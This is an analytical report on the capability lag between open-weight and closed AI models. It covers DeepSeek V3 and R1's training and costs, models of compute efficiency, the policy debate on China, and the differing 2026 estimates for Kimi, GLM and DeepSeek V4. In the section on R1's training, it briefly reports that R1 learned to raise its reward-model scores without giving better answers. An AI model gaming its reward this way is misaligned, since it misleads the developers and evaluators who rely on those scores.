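Meta matched GPT-4 in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, using about as much compute as OpenAI had. On December 26, 2024, DeepSeek, the AI company of a Chinese hedge fund, published the weights of V3, which was at least as good as Llama 3.1 405B and took less than a tenth of its training compute. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight rival to OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

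### How DeepSeek built V3

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Many of its layers contain a large set of small subnetworks, called experts. For each token, the model scores the experts and runs only those with the highest scores. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

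Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about as many tokens but used all its weights for each one, so its training took about 12 times as many operations.

If a model with this design keeps choosing the same few experts, the others learn little and the chips holding them sit idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek made a small adjustment after each training step, lowering the scores of overused experts and raising those of underused ones. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, and arranged the work so that chips could exchange data while they calculated. This overlap mattered because DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips.

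Training DeepSeek V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours in total. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on the faster H100, and notes that some people doubted DeepSeek's figure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked the figure against standard formulas, which give 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. This doesn't prove that the published figure is right, but it does mean that V3 could have been trained without a secret breakthrough or a hidden cluster of chips.

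### Learning from answers that a program can check

DeepSeek then used V3's base model to make R1. The main method was reinforcement learning, or trial and error, on questions whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason in this way alone:

1. The model receives a question, such as a competition mathematics problem, and writes 16 solutions.
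2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one. For programming problems, it runs the code on a set of tests.
3. Training makes the solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on this quantity:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the reward for one solution. Suppose a correct solution earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs problems that the model can solve sometimes but not always.

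DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it examples of how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions, and its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, because checking and correcting its work made the model more likely to reach the right answer. DeepSeek thinks the base model, which was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, already had much of this ability.

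R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples, most of which were correct solutions written by the improved model. It finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

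The method works less well where no program can check the answer. For writing and general helpfulness, DeepSeek had to train a second model to score the answers, and found that R1 learned to get higher scores without giving better answers. DeepSeek used these scores only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps.

### What R1 reproduced

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 dated December 17, 2024. It took most of o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because OpenAI's API is hard to reach from mainland China.

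| Test | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
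| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months, is measured from o1-preview, an earlier model. R1 matched the December version of o1 in mathematics only 34 days later, but still trailed it on science questions, code editing and factual knowledge. In the distillation experiments, too, reasoning spread more easily than knowledge.

DeepSeek probably needed less than 130 days to reproduce the method. The V3 report, published in December, says that V3's final training already used solutions from an R1-series model. V3 came out 105 days after OpenAI released o1-preview and beat it on MATH-500.

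How much DeepSeek benefited from OpenAI's outputs is disputed. DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add OpenAI's answers at the end of that training. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly.

DeepSeek published R1's training method along with its weights. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* says this gave outsiders their first detailed look at how reasoning models work. A company that wanted its own reasoning model could now start from R1 or apply the same training to a different base model.

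DeepSeek released R1's weights without the filter it uses in its own service. On DeepSeek's internal safety test, 8.5% of R1's answers were unsafe with the filter and 25.2% without it, compared with 9.0% for OpenAI's o1. The downloadable version was close to o1 in reasoning but gave unsafe answers far more often.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The figure that made headlines in January 2025 was $5.6 million, the cost of training V3. DeepSeek published the cost of R1 later. Both assume that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

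| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the $294,000 spent on R1 came on top of about $6 million for the base model. The R1 figure, which is sometimes quoted by itself, is only about 5% of the total, so adding o1-style reasoning was cheap for a company that already had a strong base model.

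The V3 report states that its $5.6 million figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also omits salaries and the price of the chips, which DeepSeek owned. The Wire China puts DeepSeek's investment in AI chips at over $500 million, about 90 times the cost of the V3 run, although those chips also served other projects. So $5.6 million is a fair estimate of what an experienced team would pay to repeat the final run on rented chips, though becoming such a team costs far more. Cottier had found a smaller gap of the same kind for GPT-3, where experiments and failed runs roughly quadrupled the cost.

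### Qwen as a base for other models

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, released its first open-weight Qwen models in August 2023 and Qwen2.5 in September 2024. In November 2024, eleven weeks after o1-preview, it released a preview of a reasoning model called QwQ. Qwen3 followed in April 2025.

Qwen models come in many sizes, which makes them convenient for other developers to build on. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six small models, four based on Qwen2.5 and two on Meta's Llama. The Shanghai researchers who had distilled o1 in November 2024 also used a Qwen model.

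The Qwen-based models give another measure of the lag. OpenAI released o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model, on the same day as o1-preview. DeepSeek released its version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights 130 days later, and it beat o1-mini by 9 points on AIME, 4 on MATH-500 and 2 on GPQA Diamond.

Even the version with 7 billion weights scored 55.5% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, and came within a point of GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. At two bytes per weight, it takes up about 14 gigabytes, so it fits on a good home graphics card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for such cards matched the frontier within a year or less. This lag is the relevant one for a regulator who wants to know when individuals can run a model with a given ability at home, and it depends heavily on small models such as Qwen's.

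Scientific American reported in September 2025 that R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, more than any other open-weight model there. Download counts measure use only roughly, since one developer may download the same files many times and millions of people may use a single hosted copy.

R1's success also changed other companies' release policies. Epoch AI reports that several Chinese labs followed DeepSeek in publishing weights. It also reports that Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it opened ERNIE 4.5. By April 2026, Alibaba was showing signs of moving toward closed models.

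### Why cheaper training does not close the gap by itself

Many people concluded from V3 that huge computing budgets no longer mattered much. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had explained a year earlier why this doesn't follow. They describe a model's performance p as the result of two conversions:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

A developer invests i dollars. The function f_h gives the number of operations this money buys, and f_a the performance those operations produce. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, and either has two effects:

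- The access effect is that a fixed level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5.
- The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys a better model. This helps the developer with the largest budget too, so the frontier moves up while others reach its old position.

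A numerical example shows how the effects combine. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose a leader trains with 10^26 FLOP, a follower with a tenth of that and a small laboratory with a hundredth. Their budgets stay constant and all three use the latest methods. The table gives the compute each would have needed with the methods of year 0 to get the same result, in units of 10^24 FLOP:

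| Year | Leader | Follower | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 600 | 60 | 6 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 360 | 36 |
| 3 | 21,600 | 2,160 | 216 |

The time until a developer with a budget k times smaller reaches the leader's original level is:

lag in years = ln k / ln 6

This gives 1.29 years, or about 15 months, for the follower (k = 10) and 31 months for the small laboratory. But by the time the follower reaches 100, the leader is at 1,000, so the follower stays about 15 months behind and the ratio between them remains ten.

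Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lag without changing this ratio. If chips also give twice as many operations per dollar every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report, the follower's lag falls to about 13 months. If the leader triples its training compute every year while the follower's stays constant, the lag grows by about seven months a year. If both triple their compute every year, the lag stays at just under ten months.

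### Testing the model on DeepSeek

V3's low cost fits the model fairly well. Amodei said that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*. By Epoch AI's estimate, Sonnet took about 11 times as much compute as V3. At a sixfold yearly gain, progress over that time would account for a factor of four to six, leaving a factor of two or three to explain. V3 was not quite as good as Sonnet, which explains part of theremainder. Amodei thought it was close to American models seven to ten months older. DeepSeek's engineering may explain the rest. Just Security reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point, calculating that by early 2025 the final training run for a model at GPT-4's level should cost about $3 million.

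R1 is harder to reconcile with the model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took 4 × 10^25. A tenfold difference implies a lag of 15 months, but R1 came out only 4.3 months after o1. This may be partly because o1 was probably built on GPT-4o, a base model from May 2024. DeepSeek could therefore draw on more than seven months of further progress, which would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about three and leave another factor of three unexplained.

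The remainder probably comes from the model's simplifications. Pilz and colleagues list three in their 2025 conference version: budgets stay constant, everyone has equal access to better methods, and developers can use only models they have trained themselves. The second assumption did not hold in late 2024, because reasoning was a new method that gave a large gain for little compute. A laboratory that worked it out quickly could catch up much faster than usual, but only once. Distilling another developer's model would violate the third assumption.

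Open weights violate the third assumption more directly. In the example, the small laboratory has to wait 31 months to train a model at the leader's original level. If the follower publishes its weights after 15 months, the small laboratory can use a model at that level the same day, without training anything. Pilz and colleagues warned that publishing weights lets others get around the cost of compute.

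Some of R1's scores may also make it look closer to o1 than it was. Pilz and colleagues point out that followers catch up on tasks with a performance ceiling, such as recognizing handwritten digits, which software has done with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. R1 and o1 both scored over 96% on MATH-500, which left little room for a difference between them. On SimpleQA, where both models had plenty of room to improve, o1 led by 17 points.

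The model's main prediction, that leaders stay ahead, has held. OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, a month before DeepSeek published R1. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were still about four months behind on Epoch AI's index, although costs had kept falling since R1.

Pilz and colleagues drew two policy conclusions from this. Governments should oversee the largest developers and require them to share what they find, because those developers will usually discover dangerous abilities first. Those abilities will then spread, so governments need to use the time in between to prepare defenses. The researchers expected this oversight to address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They didn't say how long, so R1 doesn't refute them, but it leaves much less time to prepare than the 15 months in the example.

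### The argument that China was years behind

In 2023, opponents of AI regulation often said that it would let China take the lead. In *Foreign Affairs* that June, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), in *The Illusion of China’s AI Prowess*, answered that this fear was exaggerated. Chinese researchers they had spoken to put their country's language models at least two or three years behind the American ones, and the article concluded that China trailed by "years, not months". It gave several reasons to expect the difficulties to continue:

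- Chinese laboratories mostly reproduced and adapted foreign research.
- They relied on American chips. Of the Chinese language models the authors had studied, 17 used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese ones.
- Censorship and strict AI rules made it difficult to offer a chatbot at all.

The United States could therefore regulate, even if doing so slowed its companies somewhat. *Regulate or Compete?*, a post from the same period in the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, made a similar argument and added that US export controls "all but guarantee" that China would lack the chips for the next generation of models.

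The estimate of two to three years was reasonable for the models of the time. GLM-130B, the Chinese model that was probably better than GPT-3, had come out 26 months after the GPT-3 paper. But the estimate was a bad guide to the next two years. V3 surpassed the original GPT-4 after 21 months at most, and less than 20 months after the article appeared, R1 reduced the lag behind o1-preview to 4.3 months. The article acknowledged that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner", but its policy argument relied on the lag staying long.

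With the shorter lag, that argument still works for testing and reporting duties, but not for long licensing delays. If a rule delayed every American release by six months while Chinese laboratories kept to their own schedule, a 24-month lag would still leave American companies 18 months ahead. With a 4.3-month lag, the best public model would be Chinese for almost two months. A safety test that took a few weeks would leave American companies ahead even with the shorter lag.

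The article compared two countries' industries and did not discuss open weights, which create another problem. If a US regulator had kept an American model like o1 off the market in January 2025, Americans could have downloaded R1 instead.

Censorship was less of an obstacle than the authors expected. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, which develops Qwen, had to make its models useless for mathematics or programming to satisfy the Chinese government. According to Just Security, DeepSeek does most of its censoring with separate filters in its hosted service, and the downloadable model is less restricted, though still partly censored. Qwen models have more censorship built in.

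The claim about dependence on foreign research has proved partly correct. R1 reproduced an American idea, and if American laboratories had released o1 later, DeepSeek would probably have released R1 later too. The six-month delay in the example might then shorten the American lead by less than six months. But DeepSeek also developed its own methods, including the group-scoring formula behind R1, and published them, which let American laboratories copy them.

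The assumption that AI development depends on chips has held up best. DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 on Nvidia hardware, and its chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". R1 is weak evidence that export controls don't work. The United States introduced them in 2022, but Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, argue that the real restrictions began only in October 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that DeepSeek bought most of its chips while selling them to China was still legal. The newsletter's guarantee was still too strong, because Chinese laboratories did train the next generation of models.

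Colin Kahl, a former US defense official, wrote in Foreign Affairs that American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10%. For this reason, Epoch AI thinks the gap in ability is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said it may be widening. A shortage of chips limits how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many customers it can serve, but it has not kept Chinese laboratories years behind in the models they release.

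In Washington, R1 strengthened the case against AI regulation that Toner, Xiao and Ding had disputed. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* reports that observers called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and called for cutting red tape. Lawfare describes the race with China as central to this turn against regulation. DeepSeek did not cause the change, because before R1 came out the Trump campaign had already promised to repeal existing AI rules. But after R1, supporters of regulation could no longer respond that China was years behind.

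## Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek V4: why estimates for 2026 differ

After R1, the strongest open-weight models kept coming from China. In 2026 they included Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro, the GLM-5 series from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They trailed the closed frontier on most measures, but estimates of the lag range from about two months to ten. The estimates differ mostly because people use different tests and different methods of turning scores into dates.

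### The estimates side by side

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) gave the longest official estimate, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the closed frontier. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) described a steady gap of about six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks AI models can complete. Lambert develops open models at the research institute Ai2, and Mozilla promotes open software, so neither has an obvious reason to exaggerate the lag.

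| Source | Date or period | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Average on the ECI | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Average on the ECI | 4 months |
| Lambert | February 2026 | Judgment, with an index as a guide | About 6 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | May 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
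| *How far behind are open models?* | May 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2 to 3.5 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Curve fitted to METR's task lengths | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index, on the day of release | 2 to 6 months |

Which estimate is right matters to anyone preparing for a new capability to spread. A defense that takes six months to build would be ready in time if CAISI's estimate is right, but two months late if Epoch AI's is.

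Epoch AI's average gap rose slightly, from 7 points to 8 in 2026, but it recalculated its scores between the two estimates. GPT-5 scores 150 in both versions, while o3 rose from 144 to 147. Epoch AI had compared the earlier 7-point gap to the difference between o3 and GPT-5, which is less than 3 points on the newer scale. The 8-point gap in 2026 may therefore be considerably larger than the earlier gap.

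Epoch AI's method also gives shorter lags than Raschka's, because it ignores a closed model's lead unless the lead is clear, and its scores are uncertain by several points. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on April 20, below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro had scored in November. By Raschka's rule, K2.6 was at least 153 days (about five months) behind, and Kimi K2.5 was at least 173 days behind when it came out in January.

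### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports nearly the same lag. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 after 2.2 months, the shortest lag in that data. But CAISI found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

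CAISI used a simple version of item response theory, the method behind the Progress Index. This version assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated both from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, released a day before V4 Pro, scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, which multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5, and gives it a 93% chance.

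The results on individual tests vary much more than the single score suggests:

| Test | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (competition mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
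| PortBench (translating programs into another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

All three models score close to the maximum on the mathematics test, so it no longer distinguishes them. On the two tests with unpublished questions, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 16 or 17 points.

CAISI has a political mandate. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI describes itself as a key element in efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". It committed to its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. But it gave equal weight to five fields, and two of them, abstract reasoning and hacking, had only one test each. Those two tests and PortBench were V4 Pro's three weakest, and together they carried half the weight of the nine tests it took. Another equally reasonable weighting would have produced a shorter lag.

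### Seventeen benchmarks, public and private

The same month, a non-government group reached a similar figure for private benchmarks, which are tests with unpublished questions. *How far behind are open models?* combines about 110 measurements from 17 tests. The nine public tests include GPQA Diamond, MMLU and Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on a command line. The eight private ones include METR's task lengths, two sets of FrontierMath's research-level mathematics problems, two versions of ARC-AGI, and WeirdML, which the group runs itself.

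The lag was four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten months on the private ones. In both groups, it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two groups have no tests in common, so the trend is less likely to come from a fault in one or two tests. Restricting the comparison to Chinese open models barely changed the results from July 2024 onward.

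These figures are longer than Raschka's partly because, when a new open model passes several thresholds at once, the method records a lag for each closed model that had crossed them first. In a reader's hypothetical example, V4 Pro scores between 40% and 52% on ARC-AGI-2. It would match closed models from five months earlier, but it would also be the first open model past lower thresholds that closed models had crossed eight or nine months earlier. The method would count all these lags, whereas Raschka would record only the five months. Kimi K2.5 produced a ten-month measurement in this way, although the group agrees that K2.5 itself was not ten months behind.

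The method sensibly measures how long a lead lasted before an open model ended it. This gives higher numbers than measuring the age of the newest model that an open model has matched. The method treats public and private tests alike, so it can't by itself explain the difference of about four months between them.

The quality of the data varies too. Independent testers ran every model under the same conditions on only six of the 17 benchmarks, three public and three private. Many scores on older public tests such as MMLU come from the developers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a private benchmark, and has access to most of its problems. ARC-AGI's testers send its questions to closed models through the developers' own servers, and to open models through other companies' servers. These arrangements could raise closed models' scores and make the lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is.

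### Training toward public tests

The group attributes the difference mainly to open developers training on material close to the public tests, either by failing to filter out the questions or by training on similar ones. It suspects that the lag in real work is longer still, because big closed laboratories have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, but it calls this speculation.

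Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes how developers can practise for tests without cheating. They buy reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic checks on which a model can train. Leading American laboratories pay very large sums for new environments, and the laboratories behind them buy the same ones later at a steep discount. If an environment resembles a test in the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers can keep up on that test. Lambert expects them to struggle more as closed developers move into law, accounting and healthcare, where there is less public data than in programming.

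Newer evidence comes from Amazon (2026), which released Ergo on December 1. Amazon compared it with other models on public tests and on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training:

| Test | Are the questions public? | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon Ergo | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | Yes | 77.9 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | Yes | 63.3 | 46.2 | 65.2 |
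| FrontierSWE v2 (software engineering) | Yes | 29.3 | 31.5 | 69.9 |
| ProgramBench (writing whole programs) | Yes | 24.1 | 23.5 | 68.8 |
| AI SWE (software engineering) | No | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | No | 13.1 | 20.5 | 72.6 |

K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on DeepSWE but trailed the best closed model by 27 points on Amazon's private software tasks. The gaps are even larger on FrontierSWE v2 and ProgramBench, which are public, so training toward public tests probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Difficult tasks seem to separate open from closed models whether or not the tasks are public. Large differences in ability may therefore not show up on a test where most leading models score above 70%.

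A large score gap doesn't necessarily mean a long lag. On all three of Amazon's private tests, K3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in April and May. Unless an earlier closed model outscored it, K3.1 Pro was less than 160 days behind on these tests when Moonshot published its weights. That is well short of the eight to ten months measured in May. But on FrontierSWE v2, Opus 4.8 scored 31.2, slightly above K3.1 Pro, so the lag there was at least 160 days.

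Amazon had an interest in choosing tasks that suited Ergo, and its engineers presumably know that kind of work well. This makes Ergo's lead over K3.1 Pro on the private tests less convincing, but it matters less for the comparison between K3.1 Pro and the closed models.

### Old models, missing models and faulty hosting

Current indices rank old models poorly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies the 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to every model since 2023. The index's tests are so hard that early models score close to zero, so their order depends largely on chance. The index ranked Solar Mini, a small model, above Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7B, which were better at the time, so the analysis excluded it by hand. The same problem makes the paper's longest lag, 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, less reliable than its figures for 2026.

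Cloutier and colleagues use a different set of tests for each period. They consider it a mistake to use one set for all years, because people design each test to tell apart the models of its own time. Changing the tests avoids scores near zero, but it means that points from different periods cannot be compared.

Changes to an index can also make comparisons between scores from different months misleading. On June 4, Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) listed Kimi K2.6 at 53.9 points. Two weeks later, under version 4.1 of the index, GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model so far with only 51, because the newer version was harder. Claude Fable 5 had 60 points in June, while its successor Fable 5.1 had 53 in October.

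Missing results cause a different error. If a tester never ran the first open model that could have passed a threshold, a later one is counted as the first and the lag looks longer. The 17-benchmark group dropped measurements where this seemed likely to matter. Claude Opus 4.7 decided which to drop, and the researchers overruled it only to keep measurements it had rejected. The problem is more likely with private tests, because only their owners can run them. According to a reader's comment in May, the newest Chinese model that METR had tested was a version of Kimi K2 from November 2025. Mozilla's estimate uses METR's data, so it may be based on very few recent open models.

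Chance also favors closed models. The first model to pass a threshold often had a lucky run, and most testers evaluate more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to pass early by luck.

The owners of private tests don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer's servers, so METR, Epoch AI and the WeirdML team run Chinese models through other companies that promise not to keep the data. These hosts sometimes make mistakes that weaken a model slightly, and a tester may not notice. Such mistakes would make the lag look longer, mainly on private tests.

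It probably isn't the main explanation, though. CAISI ran V4 Pro on chips it controlled, after checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, and still found a lag of eight months. Evaluators can run a model this way only once its weights are out. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was limited to a small selection of tests because of hosting arrangements.

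### Kimi K3 on different indices

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. Demand was so high that within days the company stopped taking new subscribers, as Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported, and it planned to publish the weights by July 27. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous blogger's analysis, calculated its lag on two indices and by two methods. With Raschka's figure, that makes five answers for one model:

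| Measure | Lag of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest closed models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Progress Index, from first closed model to publication of the weights | 95 days (3.1 months) |
| ECI, nearest closed models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |

The range in the top row comes from the two closed models that scored closest to K3. K3 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which was released 49 days earlier, and lower than Claude Fable 5, which was released 37 days earlier. Trend-line estimates instead fit a curve to each country's best models and measure the distance between the curves. They are less sensitive to a single outlier but slower to reflect a real change.

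The choice of index makes a larger difference. Agent tasks and short programming problems, both strengths of K3, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, instead uses the results to estimate how difficult each test is and how well it separates models of similar ability. The ECI includes FrontierMath, on which K3 did poorly, scoring below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. scaling01 argues that the ECI measures general ability better, while the Artificial Analysis index is closer to everyday usefulness.

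Neither index is precise enough to determine the size of the lag. For K3, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. The top of that range is level with GPT-5.5, which was less than three months old, and the bottom is just below GPT-5.2 Pro. An error of two or three points in either direction can therefore shift the estimated lag to anywhere from about three to seven months.

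Separate gaps for each skill are easier to act on than a single number for the overall gap. Mozilla reports, based mostly on developers' own results, that K3 came within half a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In professional work judged by experts, K3 was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, which means that Fable 5 should win about 63% of comparisons. The gap was wider for finding several facts in a very long text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. None of the 35 tests that Moonshot published for K3 measured this ability.

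### American open-weight models

The United States had no open-weight model near the frontier at the start of 2026. In June the best American one was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scored 47.7 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 53.9 for Kimi K2.6. The next best, Google's Gemma 4, scored 39.2.

Two stronger models followed. Meta published Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights, on October 15, and the start-up Reflection AI published Beam, with 501 billion, the next day. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that they had roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open models. Excluding them, he counted more than 20 Chinese models ahead of the best Western one. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reported that both still trailed the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench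 2.1, by their developers' own scores. Reflection hoped to compete by using fewer tokens per task.

A week later, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. But Astra beat it by 22 points on Amazon's private software tasks.

Amazon Ergo was a bigger advance than either October release. It scored 65.4 on those private tasks, compared with 28.1 for Muse Spark Open and 26.4 for Beam. When Amazon released it, Ergo was at about the level of Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index, 175 days behind the closed frontier.

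If only American companies published weights, the running lag on December 3 would have been 177 days instead of 93. Chinese releases shortened it by almost three months on this index. The difference was probably much larger in the summer, when Nemotron 3 Ultra was the best American alternative. A US rule that stopped American companies from publishing weights would not have changed the lag at either time.

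### Is the lag still shrinking?

*How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag has grown since R1. R1 is an unusual starting point, because DeepSeek got a one-time boost from reproducing o1's method. Even R1's success depends on the test. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that on WeirdML no open model had caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models after 11 months. DeepSeek V3, released less than a month before R1, has the longest lag in the Artificial Analysis data, so the lag shrinks if an analyst measures from V3 instead of R1.

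Lambert wrote in February that new open models set off talk of catching up every four to six months, but that the gap had stayed at about six months. He thought a gap of six to nine months was most likely in future. He was more surprised that open models had kept pace at all, given how much more money the American laboratories have for research, data and computing.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models take half as long to catch up in each new period. They measure the time until an open model matches the closed model that began the period. For reasoning models this took 8.5 months, from o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated R1 in May 2025. For agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But GPT-5.2, released 17 days after Opus 4.5, scored higher on their tests, and GLM-5.2 passed it after six months. If the agent period began with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up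 time would fall by less than a third rather than by about half. Because the rule is based on only three periods, it depends heavily on which closed model is chosen to begin each one.

Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores make open models look better than they are. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on their combined tests, but they preferred Fable 5 for their own work.

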